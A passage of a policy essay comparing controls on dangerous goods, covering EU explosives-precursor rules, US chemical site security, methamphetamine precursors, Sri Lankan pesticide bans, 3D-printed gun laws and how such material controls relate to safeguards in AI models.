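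Many countries outside the group also copy its lists into their own laws. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro formally committed to following its rules, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier.

Both systems are designed mainly for governments and large buyers. Someone who buys a small amount of an ordinary product in their own country does not need an export license, and international inspectors will not review the purchase.

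### Goods with millions of buyers

Many of the chemicals that people have misused to make explosives are also in products for homes, farms and workshops. So many people buy these products that checking each buyer would be very expensive. If ten million people a year bought a product and each check took ten minutes, the checks would occupy about 1,000 people full time. For a chemical with 200 legitimate users, the same checks would take about 33 hours a year. Officials could spend a whole day on each user instead, which would make the checks far better.

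The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) sets different rules for different buyers. Its strictest rules cover a short list of "restricted" explosives precursors. Members of the public can't buy these above a set strength unless their country offers licenses and grants them one. Businesses that use the chemicals in their work don't need a license, but sellers have to check that the buyer is a real business with a plausible need.

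Before granting a license, officials carry out security screening, including a criminal background check, according to EUbusiness's summary of the rules. They also consider whether a weaker product or a different chemical would work. This is sensible because an honest buyer who can use something else loses little if refused.

Sellers must also report suspicious transactions, large losses and thefts to the authorities within 24 hours. This duty covers a longer list of chemicals that the public can still buy freely, and it applies to online marketplaces as well as shops. It adds little burden because nobody has to approve ordinary purchases in advance. But it depends on a shop assistant noticing something odd, and a calm customer with a believable story may not seem suspicious.

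The regulation has applied since 1 February 2021. It replaced weaker rules from 2013, under which countries had adopted very different systems, and it restricted two more chemicals.

### The lapse in American site security

Someone who steals chemicals from a factory or warehouse avoids the checks on buyers. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security began to regulate security at high-risk sites through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the programme's work and its end in *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

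About 45,000 American sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. The department classed about 3,200 of them (7%) as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of the chemicals they held. These sites had to meet 18 standards for things such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and they found problems such as incomplete alarm systems and missing background checks.

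The programme also checked staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. When it ended, it was continuously checking about 500,000 people. Over its lifetime it found 13 people on the list. Being on the list doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack, and nobody knows what these 13 would have done. But the checks addressed the threat from insiders, and they cost the government only about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person.

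The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate just before the summer break (Axios, 2023). More than three years later, Congress still hasn't renewed it. Sites now decide for themselves how much security they need, and companies can't check the watchlist on their own.

Restarting the programme would take staff and money as well as a vote. The department's proposed budget for 2026, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), removed $40 million and 178 full-time posts. The number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. The department still offers voluntary advice and training but has stopped most site visits.

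GAO recommended voluntary staff vetting as a partial remedy. The department disagreed. Officials said a voluntary scheme could attract far more sites than the old one and would raise privacy and legal problems. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

The department has not assessed the effects of ending the national programme overnight, although the sudden end might have shown how much difference the programme made. It also no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors could easily use. We can learn little from the absence of a major chemical attack since 2023, because such attacks were also extremely rare while the programme was running.

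### What happened to methamphetamine in 1995

Illegal drugs provide much better evidence, because millions of people use them and hospitals, clinics and police keep records. In 1995 American authorities shut two large companies that supplied precursors for methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) treated the shutdown as a natural experiment, meaning a sudden change that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing outcomes before and after it.

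| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
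| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people arrested also fell by 55%. These are very large effects for any drug policy, and so many sudden changes are hard to explain by coincidence. Controlling precursors can clearly reduce harm. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

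The shutdown had a temporary benefit. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, it prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions, though the true figure depends on the shape of the recovery. An evaluator who looked only at the price would have concluded that the effect lasted only four months.

Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to an unusually concentrated supply. So much of the precursor trade passed through a few companies that closing two of them disrupted the whole market. They doubt that the authorities could do the same with drugs whose supply is less centralised. Repeating it with methamphetamine also became harder once producers had found other sources.

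American states later restricted sales of the cold medicines that small producers used to make methamphetamine. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states that acted at different times and estimated that the laws cut the number of illegal laboratories by 36%. Having fewer laboratories benefits the people who live near them. But Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied stricter laws that required a prescription, and found no evidence of an effect on methamphetamine's price. They concluded that people would probably keep using about as much of the drug, because production could move out of state.

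Methamphetamine production moved, mostly to Mexico. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites federal figures showing that American production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015. Many small American producers were gone, but the drug had become cheaper and stronger. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

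Czech controls also had mixed results. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* concludes that tighter rules were not necessarily effective and that organised crime became more involved. Controls that stop amateurs can leave more of the market to professionals, who are better at evading later controls.

### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In Sri Lanka, restricting dangerous chemicals had a much more lasting effect. In 1995 the country had the world's highest suicide rate, about 47 deaths per 100,000 people, and pesticides caused most of these deaths. The government banned several of the most toxic pesticides in the 1990s. By 2005 the rate had fallen to 24, according to *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of how researchers influenced the policy.

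A second round of bans took effect in stages between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* compares the deaths that followed with the earlier trend:

| Deaths per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides involving pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| All other suicides | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| All suicides | 18.3 | 14.3 |

Pesticide suicides fell by 4.3 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods rose by only 0.2. Even if people switching methods caused all of that rise, switching offset only about 5% of the reduction, so s in the formula for substitution between two routes would be close to zero. In 2015, there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the earlier trend predicted, with a plausible range of 574 to 1,389.

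*Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate by Knipe and colleagues that Sri Lanka's overall suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, mainly because of pesticide regulation, and that this fall has saved 93,000 lives.

The bans may not be the only reason deaths fell. Sri Lanka also improved hospital treatment and adopted a national prevention strategy, and its civil war ended in 2009. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* says only that the bans appear to have contributed. It adds that restricting access may not be enough for young women, who had the highest suicide rates among Sri Lankan women. But two rounds of bans and two falls in deaths are stronger evidence than one of each.

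The government also had to keep tracking which products were causing deaths and ban more of them as the pattern changed. A list left unchanged since 1995 would probably have prevented fewer deaths.

In *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (2008), Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues examined farm output and costs after the first bans and found no drop in productivity. Farmers could still buy less toxic pesticides, so they had little reason to demand the banned ones or create an illegal market for them.

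### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

A shortage of methamphetamine creates an opportunity for anyone who can supply it. When the price tripled in 1995, finding new precursors, a new method or a new country to work in became far more profitable. Addicted customers kept paying, so the first suppliers to get round the control profited, and others could then copy what they had done.

Nobody profits from finding a replacement for a banned pesticide used in suicides, and people at risk don't share replacements with one another as drug producers do. Many suicidal crises are also brief, so a person who can't immediately get something lethal may survive until the crisis passes. The substitute pesticides were also less toxic, so people who used them were more likely to live, whereas drug producers who switched precursors could still make the same drug.

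People planning an attack fall somewhere between the two. Like people in a suicidal crisis, they usually don't have suppliers competing for their business, and a lone attacker needs materials only once. But attackers may plan for months, and a determined one will look for substitutes. A well-funded organisation can pay others to find them, and a state can build its own factory.

Delay may therefore matter more for attacks than it did for drugs. Righetti assumes that most people planning a biological attack give up within three months. If the same is true of chemical attacks, a control that delayed someone by four months could end most attempts, even though the drug market recovered in that time. The comparison is rough, because four months is how long a whole market took to recover, and one person without contacts might need longer.

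This suggests that chemical controls protect best against isolated people who can be discouraged. AI could weaken that protection if it gives an isolated person some of the help that a drug producer gets from the market. The methamphetamine and pesticide studies can't test this because the changes they measured came before modern chatbots.

### Measuring the explosives rules

The European Commission evaluated the 2013 explosives rules before it proposed stricter ones. In the preamble to the 2019 regulation, lawmakers wrote that the old rules had helped reduce the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from getting precursors, and that controls differed too much between countries.

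Attacks continued after the first rules took effect. The European Commission names five cases between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives, including the attacks in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. The rules therefore did not stop everyone, but these cases can't show how many people the rules did stop, because an attack that never happens seldom leaves a record.

Counting attacks is a poor way to find out whether controls on chemicals reduce harm. Suppose a region averages one attack a year and a new law halves the rate. The expected number over the next five years falls from five to 2.5. Researchers would need to see at most one attack in that time to be reasonably sure that the fall was not luck, and even with the law working, there is only a 29% chance of that. Two attacks would not be enough, because chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in eight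 if the law did nothing.

Other things would also change during those five years. Police might get better at finding plots, or terrorists might switch to knives and vehicles. Bombings could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the chemical controls, or rise even though the controls were preventing some attacks.

Officials can also count events such as license refusals, thefts and reports of suspicious purchases. The Commission set up a monitoring programme to track the results of the 2019 regulation as well as its final impact. But counts of these events are hard to interpret. If reports of suspicious purchases double, there may be more plots, or shop staff may have become more alert. It would be more useful to know how many reports led police to a real plot, and whether police would have found it without the report.

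The European Union's 2019 regulation set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for its evaluation, five years after the rules began to apply. That is too short a period for the number of attacks to show much about whether the regulation reduced harm. In a February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda, the European Commission listed restricting terrorists' access to explosives among its achievements of the past decade, but this describes the laws Europe has passed and does not measure the harm they have prevented.

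Test purchases would show more clearly whether sellers follow the rules. Officials could send trained buyers to a random sample of shops and websites and record how often sellers asked for a license or reported the attempted purchase. Researchers could repeat the test every year without waiting for an attack, but it wouldn't show how many attacks the rules prevent.

### Keeping the lists up to date

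Even without AI, lists of controlled chemicals tend to fall behind the people they are meant to stop. The EU's drugs agency assessed nine high-risk drug precursors in 2025, but EU controls on them did not apply until 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). In the meantime, producers could sell their stock or look for substitutes.

European lawmakers are trying to shorten this delay for drugs. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a law that would merge two existing regulations and adapt more easily to changes in the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Two committees of the European Parliament backed a draft in November 2026 by 85 votes to 4. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026), the draft would ban "designer precursors", which people create to replace controlled chemicals, and make online marketplaces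 check a seller's authorisation before a listing appears. The draft isn't law yet and covers drugs rather than weapons, but controls on explosives and weapons have the same trouble keeping up.

AI could help people find dangerous chemicals that are not on any control list. The Chemical Weapons Convention already partly addresses this, because its ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, whether or not it is listed in the treaty's schedules. A prosecutor can use that rule after an arrest, but it helps a customs officer much less, because the officer has to decide whether to let a container through without knowing what the buyer intends.

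In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisation's scientific advisers also suggest that companies selling chemical design software could verify who their users are and why they want it, block requests for prohibited chemicals, and test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The advisers want the OPCW to list warning signs of misuse for national authorities to look for, and to keep track of which companies offer such software to the public without checks.

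The OPCW's advisers also propose using AI to help maintain the lists, by identifying chemicals that deserve attention before anyone misuses them, and to search countries' declarations for inconsistencies. Inspectors handle a lot of paperwork, so finding errors faster could give them more time for site visits. The advisers insist that experts should still make the judgements, because a false accusation against a country would be serious.

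Most of these measures are recommendations and are not yet working safeguards. User checks work only if a company controls access to the software, so they don't cover free tools that people have already downloaded. For those tools, the remaining checks are on chemicals, equipment and laboratories.

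## Can controls work once people can make the object at home?

Controls on chemicals usually depend on a seller who can refuse a sale. Someone who makes a weapon at home from ordinary goods may never have to buy from one. Guns made with 3D printers are the clearest example, because the designs are free online, some printers cost a few hundred dollars, and the same printers can make toys or prosthetic limbs.

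A serial number lets police trace a gun to the dealer who first sold it. Home-made guns often have none, so people call them "ghost guns". People make them with 3D printers, computer-controlled cutting machines, or kits of nearly finished parts. American lawmakers have tried to control these guns at four points.

| Control | Who has to comply | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Files | People who share gun designs | Some states restrict sharing, and recent rulings favour them |
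| Kits and parts | Sellers | The Supreme Court upheld a federal rule in 2025, but a judge blocked parts of it for some parties in 2026 |
| Making and possession | Gun owners | 17 states ban printed guns or require serial numbers |
| Printers | Manufacturers and sellers of printers | New York and California passed laws in 2026, but neither yet requires blocking technology |

### The 2013 files and the fight over publishing them

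In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by law student Cody Wilson, put the files for a printable pistol online. Within days the US State Department told it to take them down, arguing that letting foreigners download them amounted to exporting arms. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were appearing on other websites.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan. Responsibility later moved to the Commerce Department, whose export rules require a license to post certain ready-to-use gun files online. Throughout this period, the files remained available elsewhere.

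American courts still haven't settled when computer code counts as protected speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on 3D printers, describes three appeals court decisions from 1999 to 2001 that agreed code can be speech but disagreed about when. In 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled on Defense Distributed's challenge to a New Jersey law against distributing printable gun files. It held that code is inherently functional, so anyone claiming protection must show that the particular code expresses something. A federal court in Florida soon applied the same reasoning to a California law.

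These rulings make it easier for a state to punish people who publish gun files, but they don't remove the copies already in circulation. Rules on files may still keep the designs off large, respectable websites, which would deter some casual users, but a person who looks harder will probably find the designs elsewhere.

### What an AI-generated design would add

A popular gun file has an advantage over a new design that an AI model might propose, because other people have already printed the gun, fired it and reported what went wrong. The first person to use the new design would have to find out whether it works, and a gun that fails can injure the person holding it. The 40,000 toxic molecules that drug-discovery software proposed in 2022 were also untested, since nobody had made them. People have even less reason to take the risk with guns, because tested designs are free.

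A chatbot might be more useful for explaining why a print failed than for supplying facts, just as correcting mistakes seemed to matter more in the biology trials. But 3D printing is a popular hobby, and its videos and forums already offer that kind of help, so the baseline without AI is high. None of the uplift trials covered firearms, so nobody has measured how much AI adds.

Cheap printers and good files still leave some obstacles:

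- **Quality.** Home-made guns are generally less reliable than factory-made ones. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made guns and killed two people nearby. His weapons repeatedly failed.
- **Skill.** A printer makes parts, and the user still has to produce sound ones and turn them into a working gun.
- **Regulated components.** American federal law mainly regulates one part of a gun, the frame or receiver. European Union law also controls other essential parts, and many countries restrict ammunition, so a home gunmaker there has more left to obtain.

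Getting enriched uranium is far harder than overcoming any of these obstacles. Japan has some of the world's strictest gun laws, but in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, a man there killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had made himself.

### How many guns, and how many of them printed

According to *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, an Associated Press report (Lieb, 2026), American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and submitted them to federal authorities in 2017. By 2023 the number was nearly 27,500, about 17 times as many. Some of that growth may reflect police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns.

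The Justice Department report behind these figures did not include the number of guns that came from 3D printers. The best-known estimate of the trend comes from Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that sponsored California's printer bill. Using data from twenty cities, Everytown found that recoveries of printed guns rose by about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026). Growth that fast is much easier from a small starting number, and the figure doesn't show what share of ghost guns are printed.

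*Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports state figures showing that the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns in California fell by 17% in 2025 and by 37% since 2021. This implies a fall of about 24% from 2021 to 2024, so the decline has sped up. California tightened its rules on ghost guns in 2022, the same year as the federal rule on kits, and the timing suggests that the rules helped. But firearm homicides in the state also fell by 19% in 2025, and if gun crime fell overall, police would have recovered fewer ghost guns even without the rules.

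The rise in printed guns and the fall in California's total might mean that some people switched from kits to printers but more gave up. That would be partial substitution, as with most of the controls on chemicals. This is only a plausible reading, because the figures cover different places and years.

Most Americans who want a gun don't need to make one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites an estimate of 433.9 million guns in civilian hands. Printing matters more to people who can't legally buy a gun. Everytown's examples include a teenager in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns, and a man on probation for domestic violence who was running a workshop in his apartment.

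In early 2026 police in Santa Rosa seized three 3D printers and 167 guns from what officials called a ghost gun manufacturing operation, but most of the guns had probably come from factories. Of the 167, 150 had obliterated serial numbers, and a gun has to have a serial number before someone can remove it. Even people who have 3D printers may therefore find it easier to obtain an ordinary gun than to make one.

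### Rules on kits and possession

A kit, unlike a printed part, passes through a business that a government can regulate. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces gun laws, applied the rules for gun dealers to kits that buyers can readily turn into working guns. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, sellers must get a federal license, check buyers' backgrounds, keep sales records and make sure the guns have serial numbers.

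Opponents argued that a box of parts isn't a firearm and that ATF had exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court disagreed in March 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven of the nine justices thought the Gun Control Act covered at least some of these products. That was enough for the government to win, because the opponents had asked the courts to block the rule for all ghost guns. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion used one commercial kit as an example of a product that qualifies. Kits that take more expertise or special tools to assemble may fall outside the rule.

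The case was about what Congress had written, so a constitutional challenge was still possible. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the restrictions on kits violate the Second Amendment right to bear arms because they conflict with a colonial tradition of home gunsmithing, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that the judge permanently barred ATF from enforcing parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and against current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The order could therefore protect more people as the group grows.

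Rules on possession apply however someone got the gun. Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, according to a count by Everytown that Lieb cites. New York's act regulating printers also makes it a crime to use one to make ghost guns or their components, according to the New York State Assembly's *A10005 Summary*. These laws give police grounds for an arrest when they find a workshop, even if nobody has fired a shot. But police have to find the workshop first, and a printer in a bedroom is easy to hide.

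### Printers that refuse

New York and California now want 3D printers to include technology that blocks the printing of gun parts. Printing normally begins with a digital model of an object, which software slices into thin layers and turns into instructions for the printer. With blocking technology, an algorithm would first compare the object's shape with a library of known gun parts, and the printer would start only if there was no close match.

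The check could run in the printer's built-in software (firmware), so that every job has to pass it. It could also run in the slicing software, but then the printer would have to reject instructions from any other program. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compares the matching to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photo. Julian Chultarsky says the technology is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem", though his company, Physna, develops software for comparing shapes and would benefit if governments agreed.

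New York's governor signed the first such law in May 2026. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, said it could be "a complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). The law's text, in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), covers cutting machines as well as printers. A group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write regulations. The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns police have seized, and share it with companies developing the blocking technology. If the experts decide that blocking isn't feasible, the regulations must wait until they find that it is. Lieb reports that the requirement would not begin before 2029 in any case.

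California's final law is weaker than the June draft, which required the state's Department of Justice to set standards itself and would have banned non-compliant printers from December 2029. Legislators changed this in August. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the department must instead check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a suitable standard. The standard must also show that blocking is technologically feasible. The department would then have two years to write its rules, and the ban would begin a year after that. If ASTM published in mid-2029, the ban might not start until 2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

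Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, an article for a 3D-printing news site, argues that no reliable detector is possible because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts. He predicts that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard, which leaves the law "effectively neutered".

He may be right about the law, but his argument is weaker on the technology than he thinks. Recognising a file that thousands of people have downloaded is fairly easy, much as antivirus software recognises a known virus, but recognising every possible gun part, in any shape, is far harder and may well be impossible. A standard could require only the recognition of widely downloaded files.

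### Errors, privacy and open-source machines

A stricter detector catches more altered gun files but also blocks more harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that a harmless pipe can look like part of a gun.

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes would block many harmless print jobs. Lieb gives an industry estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. Assume, for illustration, that each printer runs one job a day, one job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the detector catches 90% of gun parts while wrongly blocking one harmless job in 1,000. Each day it would stop 27 of the 30 gun jobs and about 3,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked jobs would be a gun part.

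A DNA supplier with the same problem can ask an expert to review the order and phone the customer. Home printing has no such review, so a harmless job stays blocked unless the user can appeal, which means letting a stranger look at the design.

Supporters reply that the standard can limit both kinds of error. California's June draft required such limits and barred officials from demanding a detector that never misses. Everytown's case is partly about "teenagers tempted to use a home 3-D printer", and a detector that stopped most of them would be useful even if experts could defeat it. This argument applies the weak claim about materials to a machine. It is reasonable for guns, since preventing even some from being made leaves fewer that can hurt someone.

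Critics mainly object that the bills won't stop the people who matter most. The California Rifle & Pistol Association says that skilled users will modify their files or machines and that criminals will buy printers in other states. Even the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both bills, told Lieb that "it's not going to work". State borders are a weak barrier. Of the guns that California police recovered and traced in 2025, 42% came from out-of-state dealers. But manufacturers may not want to make separate printers for two of the largest states. Farrar suggests in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the rules could change printers sold everywhere.

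If blocking works, AI could matter more, because a detector built from known files would be least reliable against new designs, and AI may make those easier to produce. Anyone who used a new design would lose the benefit of other people's testing, so the detector would still make the work harder. Screening for synthetic DNA has a similar weakness with AI-designed sequences.

Privacy depends on where the check happens. If the printer sends each design to a company's servers, the company could see an inventor's unpatented product or an artist's unfinished work. EFF complained that an April draft of the New York law had no safeguards against the most intrusive kinds of scanning. Checking designs inside the printer would keep them private, but the printer would need regular updates to recognise new gun files, and manufacturers would have to stop people from extracting the library it checks against.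 Another possibility is to compare designs in encrypted form, as SecureDNA does with DNA sequences, though judging whether two shapes are similar may be harder to do under encryption than matching sequences.

Open-source printers are the hardest to control because their owners can read and change the software. Many hobbyists and small companies like them for the same reason. If a printer accepts only its manufacturer's software, owners lose that freedom and the manufacturer controls what they can use. EFF fears that established companies could use the New York working group to shut out competitors. One open-source advocate, quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*, objects that "we don't require lathes to phone home before turning metal".

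California's June draft told officials to consider designs for gun-blocking technology that would work with open-source machines. But an owner who can change all of a printer's software can also remove that technology. The draft dealt with this by making it a crime to disable the technology with intent to manufacture guns, but the final law leaves that crime out.

### Building a control into a general-purpose machine

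Many colour copiers are built not to copy banknotes, which shows that a general-purpose machine can enforce a narrow ban. But these copiers rely on a special pattern that central banks print on their notes. People who design illegal guns have no reason to mark their files, so a 3D printer has to identify an object from its shape. The same part may belong to a gun or a garden tool, and the printer can't detect what the owner will do with it.

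The control also has to work when the machine's owner tries to bypass it. A company that makes DNA keeps its equipment and screening software on its own premises, where customers can't alter them. Someone with a printer at home can spend as long as they like trying to get around the check, without anyone noticing their failed attempts.

New York and California regulate sales, so printers already in use will still print whatever their owners want. If owners replaced a fifth of the remaining old printers each year, about half would still be running after three years and a third after five. A benchtop synthesizer is a better candidate for a built-in check because few laboratories own one and it makes only one kind of product.

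Controls built into printers inconvenience everyone who uses one. With 3 million printers and very few people making guns on them, a small inconvenience for each user can add up to more than the benefit, particularly if a prohibited buyer can get a factory-made gun instead. Built-in controls make most sense when the forbidden product is easy to recognise and the machine is its main source. Printed guns meet neither condition in the United States, though printers may well be the main source in a country with few other guns.

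New York and California could at least learn how effective blocking technology is, but only if police record which ghost guns were 3D-printed and, when they seize the printer, whether it had the technology.

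## Where would controls on buying and making do most good?

A printer in someone's home is a poor place for a check, because the owner can alter the machine and may be able to get a gun elsewhere. Other control points (places in a supply chain where someone can apply a check or restriction) work much better. A good control point has most of these features:

- most ways of causing the harm need the item
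- few firms sell it
- sellers can easily verify that a buyer is legitimate
- people who can't get it have only poor substitutes
- each check is cheap
- the same rules can apply in many countries

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, used similar reasoning when it chose synthetic DNA over more than 200 alternatives. IFP contrasts gene-length DNA with an ordinary growth medium for bacteria. Hobbyists already make the medium themselves, so restricting its sale would achieve almost nothing.

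The table rates seven control points as good, fair or poor on each test. A "j" marks a rating based mainly on judgement. The other ratings are based on a count, a price, a law or a well-established fact, though all the cutoffs between good, fair and poor are judgements.

| Control point | Most routes need it | Few sellers | Buyers easy to verify | Poor substitutes | Cheap checks | International coverage |
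|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Good: every nuclear bomb needs it | Good: few plants make it | Good (j): most users are governments or licensed operators | Good: in practice only enriched uranium or plutonium will do | Fair (j): inspections are expensive, but there are few sites | Good: the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024 |
| Listed chemicals | Fair (j): some toxic chemicals are not on the lists | Fair: few firms handle Schedule 1, many make Schedule 3 | Fair (j): easy for Schedule 1, harder for industrial chemicals | Fair (j): some unlisted chemicals are also dangerous | Fair (j): inspectors mostly check what governments declare | Good: all but four countries have joined the treaty |
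| Explosives precursors | Fair (j): home-made explosives need them, stolen ones do not | Poor: ordinary shops sell them | Poor: some have millions of buyers | Poor (j): many ordinary products are dual-use | Fair (j): reporting odd purchases is cheap, checking everyone is not | Fair (j): the EU has common rules, but many sellers are elsewhere |
| Synthetic DNA | Fair: most engineered pathogens need it, natural ones do not | Fair: about 200 firms sell gene-length pieces | Fair (j): most buyers have an institution, some do not | Fair (j): it is hard to make at home, but live pathogens exist | Good: $1.18 per customer with AI help | Fair: the US, China and the EU have 70% of suppliers, but none yet makes all of them screen |
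| Benchtop synthesizers | Poor (j): most users can order DNA instead | Good (j): only specialised firms make them | Fair (j): laboratories buy them, but machines change hands | Poor (j): DNA suppliers offer the same product | Fair (j): cheap to build in, expensive to add later | Fair (j): export controls cover the more capable machines |
| Cloud laboratories | Poor (j): most laboratory work happens elsewhere | Good: RAND found 15 organisations in 2025 | Fair (j): small providers struggle to confirm affiliations | Poor (j): contract research firms do similar work | Fair (j): staff already talk to each customer, but slowly | Poor (j): few rules mention them |
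| 3D printers | Poor (j): many guns come from factories | Poor (j): they are ordinary consumer goods | Poor (j): a purchase shows nothing about its purpose | Poor: factory-made guns are common in the US | Poor (j): false alarms would outnumber real ones | Poor (j): the new laws cover two US states |

Adding up the ratings across each row would be misleading, because a good substitute can cancel out several other advantages. For example, cloud laboratories have few providers, but that hardly matters if a customer they refuse can go to a contract research firm.

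The ratings also depend on one another. Controlling benchtop synthesizers matters little today because most people who want DNA can order it. It would matter much more if every supplier screened its orders well, because the machines would then be the obvious alternative. According to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, new chemistry and automation could make the machines far more capable and easier to get. IFP recommends certifying their security and setting standard checks for the machines and the chemicals they use.

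Among the seven control points, synthetic DNA is probably where extra effort would now do most good, even though fissile material has better ratings. Governments have guarded fissile material for decades, so most of the benefit already exists, and the priority is to keep inspectors funded and let them in. Controls on synthetic DNA have more room for improvement. By Sentinel Bio's count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on synthetic DNA security. A man-made pandemic could also kill far more people than any printed gun, so even a modest reduction in its likelihood could be worth a lot.

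International law may already require more than most governments do. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the weapons treaties and UN Resolution 1540 cover synthetic DNA and oblige countries to control it, including through screening. Governments that accepted this reading would not need a new treaty. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and countries can be slow to act on a general duty, as Malaysia was on export controls.

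### Controls on materials and safeguards in AI models

Governments could instead require AI developers to make their models refuse dangerous requests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on this. They think the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, where people try to act on its output.

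Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defenses against biological weapons on procurement and screening, because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email, for example, may be writing an advertisement or trying to steal a password, so spam filters and browser warnings protect people better than restrictions on writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to safeguards in models, which they say can hinder casual attackers.

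A great advantage of controls on materials is that they work wherever the knowledge came from. A DNA supplier that refuses an order stops that purchase whether the buyer's plan came from a closely monitored chatbot, an open-weight model or a library book. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment help in either case.

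That conclusion goes too far if AI greatly increases the number of capable people, because a control that was good enough for a few of them may no longer be enough. A shop that sells a common chemical also has much less information about a customer's purpose than a chatbot has after discussing it with them for an hour.

AI models have become far more capable since 2025, but the basic argument has survived. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences. Alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, is only one of these. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected, to become central.

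Safeguards in models can act earlier than controls on buying and making, and they can cover harms that need only ordinary goods. No seller had an obvious reason to refuse the Las Vegas attacker, and if ChatGPT had refused, he might just have used a search engine. Safeguards in models therefore help most when the goods are ordinary and good advice is hard to find elsewhere.

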